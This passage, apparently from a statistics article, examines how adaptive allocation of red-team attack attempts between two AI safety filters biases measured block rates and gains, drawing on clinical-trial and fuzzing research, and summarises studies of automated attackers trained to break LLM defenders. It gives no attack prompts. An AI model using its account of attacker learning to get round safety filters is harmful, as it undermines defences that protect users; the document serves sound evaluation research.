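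In the four-attempt example, the measured rates for defence A and defence B each average 5/12, which is too low, but the rate for whichever defence received more attempts averages 7/12, which is too high. A developer publishes this second kind of rate when they test several candidate filters, put most of the effort into the most promising one and report its block rate. Shin and colleagues warn that earlier results on negative bias could lead analysts to assume wrongly that the published figure is an underestimate. They prove that for lil'UCB, an algorithm designed to find the best option, the measured rate of the option it reports is always too high on average.

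### From biased rates to a biased gap

A measured robustness gain is biased unless the biases in the two block rates cancel. They cancel if defences A and B are identical and the allocation rule treats them alike, so the gap between the measured rates averages zero. The biases usually differ when the defences do.

In the four-attempt test, the bias in each block rate is p(1 − p)/3, downwards if the team favours the leader and upwards if it chases breaks. It doesn't depend on the strength of the other defence. The variance of a single result, p(1 − p), is largest when p is 1/2, so the defence whose true rate is closer to 1/2 has the larger bias. The table applies this formula to three pairs of defences, each with a true gap of 15 points.

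| True block rates, A and B | Average measured rates and gap, leader favoured | Average measured rates and gap, breaks chased |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | 52.0% and 68.8%, gap 16.8 points | 68.0% and 81.3%, gap 13.3 points |
| 42.5% and 57.5% | 34.4% and 49.4%, gap 15.0 points | 50.6% and 65.6%, gap 15.0 points |
| 25% and 40% | 18.8% and 32.0%, gap 13.3 points | 31.3% and 48.0%, gap 16.8 points |

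In the middle row, each measured rate is wrong by about 8 points, but the gap between them is exactly right. In the other two rows, the same allocation rule inflates one claimed gain and shrinks the other. Robertson and colleagues likewise conclude that the bias in a treatment difference can be positive or negative.

Other allocation rules behave differently. In Bowden and Trippa's simulations of the play-the-winner urn with 25 patients, the less effective treatment had the larger downward bias, and this bias grew as the difference in effectiveness grew. An urn of that kind would exaggerate a real gap between two defences' block rates. If the urn rewarded breaks instead of blocks, the stronger defence's break rate would be underestimated more, so the measured gap would again be too wide. Readers need to know the allocation rule, the budget and roughly what the true rates are to work out the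 direction of the error, so "we focused on the leader" is not enough information on its own.

### Bias is different from a false positive

A bias that appears only when the defences differ cannot raise the type I error rate, and biased rates do not necessarily raise it either. In the test with 50 attempts on each defence and then 100 on the leader, both measured rates are too low on average. But if the true rates are equal, the gap between the measured rates for A and B has almost exactly the distribution it would have if the team had fixed a split of 150 to 50 beforehand. In the four-attempt version, with both true rates at 1/2, the distributions match exactly. When the true rates are equal, an ordinary significance test with a 5% threshold therefore gives a false positive in about 5% of the 200-attempt tests.

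Thompson sampling can raise a standard test's false-positive rate. In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021) used it to assign hints and explanations to students in three university courses, then simulated similar experiments to find out how far they could trust the analysis. When two options both succeeded half the time, a standard test found a difference in as many as 13% of experiments, when it should have done so in 5%.

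The results differ because the two rules respond differently to the size of an early deficit. After a single switch at the halfway point, the trailing defence keeps the same 50 attempts however far behind it is. Under Thompson sampling, a defence whose early block rate is slightly too low gets enough further attempts to correct the estimate, but one whose rate is far too low gets hardly any, so the most misleading results are the most likely to last until the end of testing. A standard statistical test treats the trailing defence's attempts as an ordinary random sample of that size, although the sample is small because the early block rate was low.

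Williams and colleagues also found that weighting each result by the inverse of its assignment probability brought the average rates closer to the truth but only slightly changed the false-positive rate. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) reports simulations in which the estimated difference between treatments was biased only when a true difference existed. Thompson sampling and two similar rules still exceeded the nominal type I error rate of 2.5%, so they produced too many false positives even where the estimate was unbiased.

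Favouring the leader also makes real differences harder to detect. Williams and colleagues found that when one option succeeded 45% of the time and the other 55%, statistical power fell from 80% with uniform random assignment to 56% with Thompson sampling. A red team that allocated effort this way would miss more real gains and also report more false ones.

Allocation rules differ in how many false positives they produce. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations by Villar, Bowden and Wason of two-treatment trials with 100 patients, assigned in groups of ten. With no change in patients over time, the Thall and Wathen version of Thompson sampling had a type I error rate of about 9%. The rate was about 5% for a rule designed to give as many patients as possible the better treatment, and also for a much milder rule, which was just above the nominal level.

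In *Familywise error control in multi-armed response-adaptive trials*, Robertson and Wason (2018) simulated a deliberately bad allocation rule to see how far the error rate could rise. Each trial assigned 60 patients to a control and split another 60 between two treatments, starting with five each. New patients then got treatment 1 until its average outcome exceeded 0.5, and the rest got treatment 2. Treatment 1 was no better than the control, and individual outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary test gave a false positive for treatment 1 in 10.4% of 100,000 simulated trials, against a nominal 5%.

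The rule stops collecting data on treatment 1 after it has a lucky spell. Robertson and Wason say that nobody would use such a rule in a real trial, but it would be easy to use by accident in a red-team test. A team follows nearly the same rule if it attacks a new filter until the filter looks solid and then moves on to something that might break.

### When large samples help

Defenders of adaptive trials reply that these problems fade as trials grow. According to Robertson and colleagues, if each treatment's share of the patients settles towards a fixed fraction strictly between zero and one, then for common types of outcome the usual estimates become approximately normal and standard tests are valid. Simulations suggest that 50 to 100 patients are enough for one family of mild allocation rules and about 100 for urn-based rules, and many red-team tests are larger than that.

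Theorists call the more general version of this condition stability, a concept that dates from work by Lai and Wei in 1982. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) explains that an allocation rule is stable if, in large samples, the number of times it selects each option is close to a value that could have been predicted in advance. Each option's average result is then approximately normal, as in an ordinary experiment.

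Thompson sampling lacks this property when two defences are equally good, which is the null hypothesis under which a significance test needs it. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves for a version with numerical outcomes that the counts are predictable for an option that is inferior or is the only best one. If two or more options tie for best, their shares remain random however long the experiment runs. Reassuring results from simulations in which one defence is clearly better are therefore weak evidence about false positives.

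The instability is easy to calculate in the extreme case where neither A nor B ever breaks. Suppose the team has sent *a* attempts to A and *b* to B. Under the version of Thompson's rule described earlier, which favours the higher block rate, the next attempt goes to A with probability (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2), so each block on A makes another attempt on A more likely. After 200 attempts, every split from 0–200 to 200–0 is equally likely, and in about a fifth of tests one of the defences has received fewer than 20 attempts. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) cites a similar result for two equal options, in which an option's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

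Both defences score 100% in this case, so no false difference appears, but one score may rest on far fewer attempts. If the team instead uses the same rule to favour the higher break rate, the next attempt goes to A with probability (b + 1)/(a + b + 2). Each failed attack on A then makes B more likely to be attacked next, and the split settles close to even. When both defences are very strong, allocation is therefore more stable if it favours the higher break rate.

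Changing the allocation rule can preserve the large-sample argument. *Stable Thompson Sampling* widens the spread of the random draws that the rule uses to choose between options, so the rule commits more slowly. Robertson and colleagues mention limiting the allocation probabilities. A minimum of 20%, for example, would prevent a team from abandoning either defence, although the final share might still fall anywhere between 20% and 80% when the defences tie. Han instead accepts the instability. The resulting non-normal distribution depends only on how many options tie for best, so an analyst can simulate it and use it to build valid confidence intervals.

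None of this helps a team that moves effort by judgement rather than by a written rule, because no theorem establishes whether its shares of effort will settle. A large total count also does not make up for a small count on one defence, because the smaller count limits what the comparison can show.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that the judge records every block and break correctly. Automatic judges do not, and their errors alter the measured rate before allocation has any effect. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for single attempts:

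measured ASR = (hit rate × true ASR) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true ASR))

The hit rate is the share of real breaks that the judge records as breaks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real blocks that it records as breaks. In the example with two equally weak systems, whose true ASR of 50% was measured as 46% and 60%, the hit rates are 76% and 90% and the false-alarm rates are 16% and 30%. The judge's overall accuracy is about the same on both systems, so it would not reveal the problem.

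If the judge has the same error rates on both defences, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the running example's ASRs of 40% and 25% appear as 42% and 30%, and the gain shrinks from 15 points to 12. Unequal error rates can shrink the measured gain further. If the hit rate stays at 90% but the false-alarm rate is 5% on the old filter and 20% on the new one, the measured ASRs are 39% and 37.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points.

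Unequal errors occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one rule-based and one based on GPT-4, often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful ones. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. A new safeguard may well change the style of a model's refusals, and a judge tuned on the old style may then misread them.

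If the team also uses the same judge to guide the allocation, it allocates attempts by recorded block rates instead of true ones. The two equally weak systems have recorded block rates of 54% and 40%. In the four-attempt test, the first would receive the extra attempts 57% of the time. Over a long test with Thompson sampling, it would receive nearly all of them, because its recorded rate is higher. More data makes the mistake worse, because the recorded rates really do differ and a significance test gives steadily stronger evidence of that difference. The bias formula still applies, but it measures bias relative to the recorded rate, and the judge's error is added to that.

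Trial statisticians have studied this problem little. Robertson and colleagues found only two papers on RAR with misclassified outcomes, both by Li and Wang. Both papers let error rates differ between treatments but assume that the rates stay constant. More work exists on trials where the outcome of interest arrives too late to guide allocation, so investigators base allocation on an earlier, less reliable outcome. A red team is in a similar position when it uses a fast automatic judge during the test and has people review the transcripts afterwards.

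An adaptive trial can use one measure to steer allocation and another for the final comparison. StratosPHere 2, a trial of two drugs for pulmonary arterial hypertension, derives both from a single biological measurement. Its analysis plan, *StratosPHere 2*, counts a patient as a success for allocation if the measurement changes by at least 30%, but uses the full measurement in the final test. *Implementing response-adaptive randomisation in stratified rare-disease trials*, by the trial's designers, explains that the yes-or-no version makes the allocation more cautious and the full version gives the final analysis more power. Gao, Hu and Ma, in *Response-Adaptive Randomization Procedure in Clinical Trials with Surrogate Endpoints*, propose steering by a substitute outcome when few results on the main one are available in time, and find that valid inference about the main outcome is still possible.

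The four-attempt example shows how much the same separation could help a red team. Suppose a fast judge that is right 80% of the time, on blocks and breaks alike, decides where the last two attempts go, and a perfect judge then scores all four. The bias is the original 1/12 multiplied by 0.6, which is the fast judge's hit rate (0.8) minus its false-alarm rate (0.2). Each measured block rate averages 45%, compared with about 42% if the perfect judge had also allocated the attempts. The fast judge's errors reduce the bias because they weaken the link between a defence's true results and the number of attempts it receives. A judge that guessed at random would remove the bias entirely, but there would then be no reason to adapt the allocation.

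This works only if the careful judge reviews every attempt, or a random sample from each defence. If people check only the responses that the fast judge flagged as breaks, they remove its false alarms but never see the breaks it missed. If the fast judge has a hit rate of 80%, a true ASR of 40% would still appear as 32%.

A poor steering measure also wastes effort. *When to keep it simple*, a guide to when adaptive designs are worth using, advises that an intermediate outcome must strongly predict the main one, and notes that the relationship between them may change. For example, a fast judge that looks for refusal phrases may predict human verdicts well on the old filter and badly on the new one. The reporting standard for adaptive trials, *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, warns that unreliable early outcomes can lead to misleading conclusions. It asks investigators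 to describe any additional outcome that guided the adaptations and to explain why they chose it. For a red team, that means naming both the judge that steered the attacks and the one that produced the published rates, and reporting the error rates of both on each defence.

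## What happens when attackers improve during the test

The calculations so far gave each defence a fixed chance of blocking an attempt. In a real test, that chance can fall as attackers learn, or rise for other reasons. Trial statisticians call a change in outcome probabilities "drift" when it does not depend on which treatment a patient gets.

Drift distorts a comparison only when the split of attempts between the defences changes partway through the test. If the split stays constant, whether even or three to one, both defences receive the same mixture of early and late attempts. If it changes, one defence receives more than its share of late attempts, so its average is weighted towards late conditions and the other's towards early ones.

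### Simulated trials with drift

Simon and Simon (2011), in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Ten patients receive one of two equally good treatments, five on each, and the next 40 all receive whichever treatment did better. Suppose the later patients are so much healthier that every one does better than all of the first ten. The dropped treatment's five results then all rank among the lowest ten of the 50. Five results picked at random would all rank that low about once in 8,400 tries. A standard rank test assumes that any five results were equally likely to come from the dropped treatment, so it produces very strong evidence of a difference between two equally good treatments.

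They then simulated 10,000 trials of 50 patients with a less drastic rule. The first ten patients were assigned by a fair coin. After that, each patient's chance of getting the new treatment equalled the share of pairs (one earlier patient from each treatment) in which the patient on the new treatment had done better. The two treatments were identical, so the test should have favoured the new one in 5% of trials.

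| Allocation | False positives, no time trend | False positives, time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simple randomisation | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive randomisation | 4.9% | 20.5% |

These figures count only trials in which the new treatment falsely appeared better. The rule is the same for both treatments, so the old one must have falsely appeared better about as often. In total, about 41% of the adaptive trials with a trend would have shown a false difference, instead of the expected 10%.

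In the simulation, however, the average outcome rose by ten standard deviations between the first patient and the last, a steeper trend than in almost any real trial. The result shows that a standard test can fail badly under drift, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, chose more plausible trends. In their main two-treatment simulations, 100 patients arrived in groups of 10 or 20, and each outcome was a success or a failure. Both treatments began with a 30% success rate, which rose steadily over the trial by 1 to 24 percentage points, depending on the setting. The rise was meant to represent surgeons gradually mastering a new technique. The first group of patients had an equal chance of either treatment, and an allocation rule set the chances for later groups. They simulated 5,000 trials for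 each setting.

The rules differ mainly in how far they move. The mildest assigns patients in proportion to the square roots of the estimated success rates, so it stays close to an even split when the treatments perform similarly. Thompson sampling moves further. The most aggressive, the forward-looking Gittins index, tries to cure as many patients as possible over the whole trial and sometimes stops using one treatment altogether. The table sets the drift-free rates from the previous section beside the rates with drift, which Robertson and colleagues also report for groups of ten:

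| Allocation rule | False positives, no drift | False positives, success rates rise by 24 points |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | Just above 5% | Just above 5% |
| Thompson sampling (a moderated version) | About 9% | Almost 15% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 5% | Almost 25% |

The index rule's false-positive rate starts at 5% because Villar and colleagues chose the test's cut-off to give that rate when nothing drifts. The cut-off no longer kept the rate at 5% once success rates began to rise. In trials with three treatments, drift did not affect a version of the index rule that reserved a fixed share of patients for the control.

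Villar and colleagues caution that only a large trend, a change of more than 25% in the outcome probability, does serious damage. The 25% appears to be relative rather than in percentage points, because they also call the error rates of the two more aggressive rules substantial once the trend reaches 8 points, which is 27% of the starting rate of 30%. This reading also fits another of their simulations, in which the average success rate rose from 45% to 58.5%, a relative increase of 30%, as patients with a favourable biomarker became more common. The index rule's false-positive rate then reached about 17% in trials with three treatments.

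Drift also distorts real differences. With true success rates of 30% and 70%, 150-patient trials that used the index rule and an ordinary test detected the difference 81% of the time without drift and 98% with a 24-point rise in success rates. The increase in detection may not be a real gain in power, because Villar and colleagues traced a similar increase in three-treatment trials to an exaggerated estimate of the treatment's effect.

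The amount of drift in real trials is less clear. BATTLE, a lung cancer trial that recruited for three years, enrolled more smokers towards the end. But Robertson and colleagues say few researchers have tried to estimate the size of such trends.

### When the favoured defence looks worse

In both sets of simulations, patients did better as the trial went on, so the treatment with more late patients looked better than it was. Improving attackers have the opposite effect, because late attempts are the hardest to block and lower the measured performance of the defense that faces more of them.

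Suppose two identical defences each block 80% of attempts in the first half of a test and 40% in the second. The team sends 50 attempts to each in the first half. In the second half, it sends 90 to the defence that was leading and 10 to the other. The leading defence blocks 40 early attempts and 36 late ones, or 54% of its 140 attempts. The other blocks 40 early and 4 late, or 73% of its 60. The leading defence looks 19 points worse than the other, though they are identical. If block rates instead rise from 40% to 80%, the leading defence blocks 66% and the other 47%, so it looks 19 points better.

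A short formula gives the size of the error. Call the fraction of a defence's own attempts that came in the second half its late share. Then:

false gap = (favoured defence's late share − other's late share) × (late block rate − early block rate)

Here the late shares are 90/140 and 10/60, which differ by about 48 percentage points, so a 40-point fall produces a false gap of 19 points (48% of 40). A milder rule that split the second half 55 to 45 would produce a false gap of 2 points from the same fall. This is why the square-root rule performed so well in the simulations.

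The same error can reverse a real gain. Suppose the new filter's block rate is 15 points higher than the old one's in both halves of the test, and the team directs 90% of its second-half attacks at the new filter. If attacker improvement again lowers both block rates by 40 points, the new filter's pooled block rate comes out 4 points lower than the old one's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better in every period but worse overall.

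The example so far leaves out the early leader's luck. After 50 attempts on each of two equally good defences, one leads by chance, by an average of about 6 percentage points if both block 80% of attacks and about 8 if both block 40%. The last column of the table includes this chance lead. The table also covers a team that instead directs more attempts at the defence it breaks more often.

| Late effort goes to | Block rates, early then late | Early leader's pooled rate | Other defence's pooled rate | Early leader's false gap | False gap with early luck |
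|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 80%, 40% | 54% | 73% | −19 points | −15 points |
| The leader | 40%, 80% | 66% | 47% | +19 points | +24 points |
| The weaker-looking defence | 80%, 40% | 73% | 54% | +19 points | +23 points |
| The weaker-looking defence | 40%, 80% | 47% | 66% | −19 points | −14 points |

An ordinary significance test would find a difference in about half of the tests where luck and drift shift the result in opposite directions, and in more than 90% of those where they shift it in the same direction.

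The third row should worry red teams most. In this case, attackers improve during the test and the team concentrates on whichever filter is easier to break. If a new filter does well early, the team shifts its effort to the old one. Most attempts on the new filter then come from unpractised attackers, while the old filter faces the same attackers after they have improved. As a result, the developer reports a gain that is too large or does not exist. A team that concentrates on the filter that is holding up makes the opposite mistake and may discard the better filter.

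### Learning, fatigue and patching

The direction of the error depends on whether block rates fell or rose during the test, so a team needs some idea of what changed.

As attackers learn, block rates fall, and an automated attacker can learn a great deal. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model through 24 updates in each of three runs, rewarding it only for successful attacks. Tava measured its progress against a frozen copy of the original defending model, so any change had to come from the attacker. The attacker's first try succeeded on 0% to 4% of 26 attack goals at the start of training and on 58% to 81% at the end. Block rates therefore fell by 58 to 81 points, several times the largest trend in Villar and colleagues' main simulations.

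The attacker in each run produced almost 37,000 training attacks, so a test of 200 attempts is unlikely to show the same fall. Each of the 26 goals also accounts for about 4 percentage points of the result. But an attacker that trains between batches seems easily able to cause a drift of 25 points, which would be remarkable in a clinical trial.

Developers of attacking systems also change them between rounds. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a system that entered Amazon's Nova AI Challenge with four attack strategies and no planner, and had a success rate of 27.8% in the first tournament. For the second, its developers expanded it to seven strategies and added a planner. For the third, they refined the strategies and added another planner. A defence that faced this system only in the first tournament had an easier test than one that faced it only in the third.

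Human players can also learn during a test. In the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, players got immediate feedback, and the two main waves ran over two weeks, which is long enough for players to improve.

Fatigue has the opposite effect: testers who are tired or out of ideas send weaker attacks, so block rates rise. Block rates also rise if skilled testers leave early, or if a team drops each attack goal once it has achieved it, leaving only the hard goals. The defence that receives most of the late attempts then looks better without being any stronger.

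Patching also raises block rates, but it does so by changing the defence itself. The pooled block rate then averages results from two versions, one of which no longer exists. Developers are most likely to patch the defence whose weaknesses the team has just exposed. If the team keeps attacking that defence, most of its attempts may come after the patch, and the comparison partly credits the old version with the new version's results.

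Attackers often learn while developers patch, and whether attack success rises or falls depends on which is faster. In Tava's experiment, the defending model also trained, learning to refuse attacks that had worked. The median success rate of attacks on the current version of the defender still rose from 4% over each run's first three updates to 40% over the last three. The defender was at a disadvantage, because it trained half as often as the attacker and on at most 64 successful attacks at a time. A developer who patches faster might see block rates rise.

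### Learning about one defence

Attackers learn some things that work on any defence and others that work only on the one they have been attacking. Statisticians call only the first kind drift. The second kind breaks an assumption that clinical trials normally make, that a patient's outcome does not depend on how many other patients received the same treatment. A filter may well become easier to break after fifty attempts, because the attackers now know how it responds.

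Surgery is a partial exception in medicine because surgeons get better at an operation by performing it. Villar and colleagues use surgeons as their example, but they assume that every treatment's success rate rises over time, whichever one the surgeons have been practising. Their results therefore apply only to shared learning.

In a second example, two identical defences each start with a block rate of 80%, and every attempt on a defence lowers its block rate by 0.3 percentage points. The team again sends 50 attempts to each, then splits the next 100 between them 90 to 10.

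- Over the whole test, the favoured defence blocks 59% of its 140 attempts and the other blocks 71% of its 60, a false gap of 12 points.
- In the second half alone, they block 52% and 64%, which is still a gap of 12 points.
- Over the first 60 attempts on each, both block 71%.

With shared drift, looking only at the second half would have removed the gap, which is why an analysis can correct for such drift by comparing defences within the same period. That correction fails here because the attackers got more practice against one defence than the other during that period. Keeping the split constant does not help either, since a team that sent 70% of its attempts to one defence throughout would get the same 12-point gap.

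Comparing the first 60 attempts on each defence works when all the learning is specific to one defence, but it can fail when the learning is shared. The favoured defence receives its sixtieth attempt soon after the second half begins, while the other receives its sixtieth near the end, when attackers may be better at everything. Matching attempts by time handles shared learning. A team that does not know which kind of learning is occurring can match on both time and number of attempts only by dividing effort evenly throughout the test.

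With specific learning, a defence's block rate also depends on how much attackers have practised against it. In this example, it falls from 80% on the first attempt to 50% after a hundred. Researchers who claim a gain have to state how much practice the attackers had against each defence, and should include it in the estimand.

If attackers improve during the test, sending more attempts to the defence that has broken most often can amplify early bad luck. The unlucky defence receives more attempts, the attackers get better at breaking it, and its additional breaks draw still more attempts. Two identical defences can therefore end up with very different records. Sending more attempts to the defence that has broken least often tends to be self-correcting, because that defence becomes easier to break as the team concentrates on it, and it may lose its lead.

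The evidence on how much attackers' learning carries over is mixed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that successful attacks from the earlier Gray Swan competition also worked well against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part. This suggests that a good deal of the learning carries over.

Automated attackers may specialise more. As the attacks in Tava's experiment became more successful, they also became more alike. By the final check, the variety of attacks written for the same goal had fallen by 37% to 39%, though part of the fall may reflect longer attacks, because comparing attacks of similar length gives a smaller fall. One family of attacks was absent from the untrained attackers' 20 successes but made up 63% of successes late in training. The three runs started from the same models, yet that family's share of the final successes ranged from 32% to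 79%, so chance early in training seems to influence what an attacker learns.

A narrow repertoire suggests specialisation but does not prove it. Tava tested the attackers against only one kind of defender, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done against another. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) investigates why the repertoire narrows by comparing joint training to two alternatives, a frozen defender and an attacker that learns at half the rate.

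Narrow attacks can also make a patched defence look stronger than it is. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported the narrowing that Tava set out to reproduce. It also found that a defender trained alongside an attacker that had narrowed in this way still struggled against unfamiliar attacks, and suggests that the limited range of attacks in training may be the reason. If a red team keeps using its old attacks after a patch, the measured block rate can rise a lot while resistance to other attacks hardly changes.

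Specific learning also weakens one of the main corrections from clinical trials, which replays the random allocation. Simon and Simon's proof that this correction controls false positives under drift assumes that each new patient's outcome is independent of earlier assignments, given the earlier outcomes. They consider this reasonable for most trials, but it is hard to justify when attackers study each defence they are assigned to break.

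### Adaptive bias in software fuzzing

Software testers have studied learning attackers for years under the name adaptive bias. Fuzzing means sending a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to find errors. A blackbox fuzzer generates these inputs without using earlier results. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new parts of the code and modifies them to make new ones, so its chance of finding a given error changes during the test.

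Most of this research studies one program at a time, so it doesn't directly address false differences between two defences, but it is more useful for judging a defence that has not yet broken. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. One simple method divides the number of things seen exactly once by the number of inputs so far to estimate the chance that the next input will find something new. Like most such methods, it assumes that the chance of each discovery stays fixed.

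Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the risk that remains in a greybox campaign. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

A red-team test that finds no breaks can understate the current risk if attackers improved during the test. With a fixed break rate, 300 attempts without a break rule out rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the rate changes between attempts, that limit applies to its average over the test. Suppose the attackers started with no chance of success and improved steadily. An average of 1% would then mean a rate of 2% by the end, and the next attacker to use what the earlier ones learned would start at that rate.

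Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) warn in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that adaptive bias can make estimates either too high or too low. To reduce it, they divide a campaign into short stretches in which the fuzzer's behaviour changes little, and shuffle the order of the results inside each stretch so that it resembles a blackbox campaign. They then project the trend across stretches. On four of five programs, their method predicted the rate of new discoveries with at most a tenth of the error of a standard method from ecology.

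A red team could also borrow a method from fuzzing research to measure its attackers' learning. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) define adaptive bias at any point as the number of new discoveries a greybox fuzzer makes with its next input, minus the number a blackbox fuzzer makes with its own. They plan to measure it by running the two side by side from the same starting inputs. A red team could run a frozen copy of its automated attacker alongside the one that learns. If only the learning copy's success rate rises, the attacker has improved. If the frozen copy's rate changes too, the defence or the judge has changed.

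A red team can also check for attacker improvement with less effort and no second attacker. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that testers can measure adaptive bias during a campaign by comparing predictions with actual results. A red team could use the break rate so far to predict the number of breaks in its next batch against the same defence. If batches repeatedly contain more breaks than predicted, the attackers are probably improving. The team should run the check separately for each defence, because the pooled break rate also changes when the team moves effort between defences. It may also have to continue the check for the whole test. Earlier work found that adaptive bias shrinks as a fuzzing campaign goes on, but Attanayake and colleagues think it could also level off or grow again.

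## Resetting the significance threshold by simulation

A standard significance test assumes that the team fixed the split of attempts in advance. If a computer program chooses each target instead, the team can estimate how often the test gives a false positive by running the program thousands of times on simulated results from two equally good defences. If false positives are too frequent, the team requires stronger evidence before declaring a gain. Trial statisticians call this procedure calibrating the test.

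### The procedure

The steps below use the running example of filters A and B and a budget of 200 attempts.

1. Fix the allocation rule and the analysis before the first attempt. This includes any initial stage with an even split, the conditions for stopping early, the choice of judge and the measure of evidence, such as the gap between the two block rates divided by its standard error.
2. Choose a block rate for both filters to share, for example 67.5%. Run the whole 200-attempt test on a computer, letting the rule pick each target and a random number decide each outcome. Repeat this many times.
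3. Find the share of simulated tests that declare a difference. This is the false-positive rate.
4. If it is above 5%, raise the threshold until no more than 5% of the simulated tests pass it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every shared block rate that is plausible, and keep the strictest threshold.
6. Simulate tests with a real difference, for example block rates of 60% and 75%, and find how often the new threshold detects it. If power is too low, increase the budget or use an allocation rule that shifts effort less.

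The number of simulated tests limits how precisely the team can estimate the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 tests will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 10,000 tests the range is 4.6% to 5.4%, and with 100,000 it is 4.9% to 5.1%.

The team should simulate with the code it will use in the real test, because small differences in an allocation rule can greatly change the false-positive rate. Two papers studied Neyman allocation, which aims to split participants in proportion to the standard deviation of each treatment's results. Both used 50 participants, assigned the first six on each treatment without adapting, and applied the standard Wald test, but they used different procedures to steer towards the target split. *Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses* (Pin, Villar and Rosenberger, 2025) found false-positive rates of up to 52%, while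 *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) found a maximum of about 15%.

In the running example, Neyman allocation is the 106-to-94 split mentioned earlier. A team that knew the true block rates could use that split directly, but estimating the rates during the test can produce many false positives. Pin and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 82.2% when both treatments succeeded 20% of the time and adaptation began after only two participants on each treatment.

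Such a test can go wrong when one filter has faced very few attempts. Suppose filters A and B each block 80% of attempts, and A happens to block its first two. A's results show no variation, so the rule treats A's block rate as known and sends the other 48 attempts to B, which blocks 38 of them. The Wald test then gives A's rate of 100% a standard error of zero, even though it is based on only two attempts. As a result, the 21-point gap between the filters appears to be one that chance would produce less than once in 2,000 tests.

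Pin and colleagues tried several simple repairs. Splitting participants evenly whenever one treatment's results showed no variation cut the false-positive rate from about 80% to 8%, but also removed much of the benefit of adapting. Splitting the first 30 of the 50 participants evenly still left false-positive rates of up to 19%. They concluded that none of the existing repairs was reliable and derived new target splits based on a more robust test.

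### Why one guessed block rate is not enough

Under adaptive allocation, the false-positive rate can be highest at a block rate other than 50%, so a single calibration at 50% may miss the worst case. Step 5 is still easy to skip, because it multiplies the amount of computing and because calibrating at 50% looks cautious. Individual results vary most at that rate, and for many fixed splits the false-positive rate is highest there.

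The four-attempt design, which gives each defence one attempt and the leader two more, is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the team declares a gain only when the measured gap is the largest possible, meaning that one defence blocks every attempt and the other blocks none. Let p be the block rate that the two defences share.

- The first two results must differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p). If they match, neither defence can finish with a perfect lead.
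- The leader must then block both extra attempts, which has probability p².
- The false-positive rate is the product, 2p³(1 − p).

This is 12.5% when p is 50% and rises to a maximum of 21.1% when p is 75%. The table compares it with the figures for two other ways of using four attempts: an even split of two on each defence, and a rule that sends the last two attempts to the defence that looks weaker.

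| Shared block rate | Even split | Leader favoured | Breaks chased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0% | 2.3% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 7.0% | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 14.6% | 0.2% |

When both defences block 50% of attempts, all three designs have the same false-positive rate, so a team that calibrated only at 50% would conclude that adapting does no harm. But if both defences actually block 75% of attempts, favouring the leader produces three times as many false positives as an even split.

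The same thing happens in tests of realistic size. Tang, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *A Burn-in(g) Question*, studied two-treatment trials that use Thompson sampling, sometimes after a burn-in, an initial stage with an even split. They measured evidence with Thompson's P, the probability that one treatment is better, calculated at the end of the trial. They set the threshold to give 5% false positives when both treatments have a 50% success rate, then calculated the actual false-positive rate for every shared success rate from 0 to 100% in one-point steps. The table gives the highest false-positive rate they found.

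| Share of participants in the even-split stage | Worst false-positive rate, 60 participants | Worst false-positive rate, 240 participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| All | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Quadrupling the trial size barely helped, but lengthening the even-split stage helped much more. Tang and colleagues suggest making that stage at least half the trial when strict error control is not the priority. The error rate slightly exceeded 5% even in the trial of 240 with no adaptation, because success counts are whole numbers and a threshold that fits one success rate exactly may not fit another.

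With 60 participants and no even-split stage, errors were worst when both treatments succeeded more than 90% of the time. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of runaway split described earlier for defences that never break.

This matters for red teams because good defences often block more than 90% of attempts, as every model did in the Gray Swan competition described earlier. If a team uses Thompson sampling to favour the stronger defence and calibrates its threshold at a 50% block rate, it may be testing defences for which that calibration is least accurate. If the team instead favours the defence that breaks more often, the worst errors occur with defences that block less than 10% of attempts.

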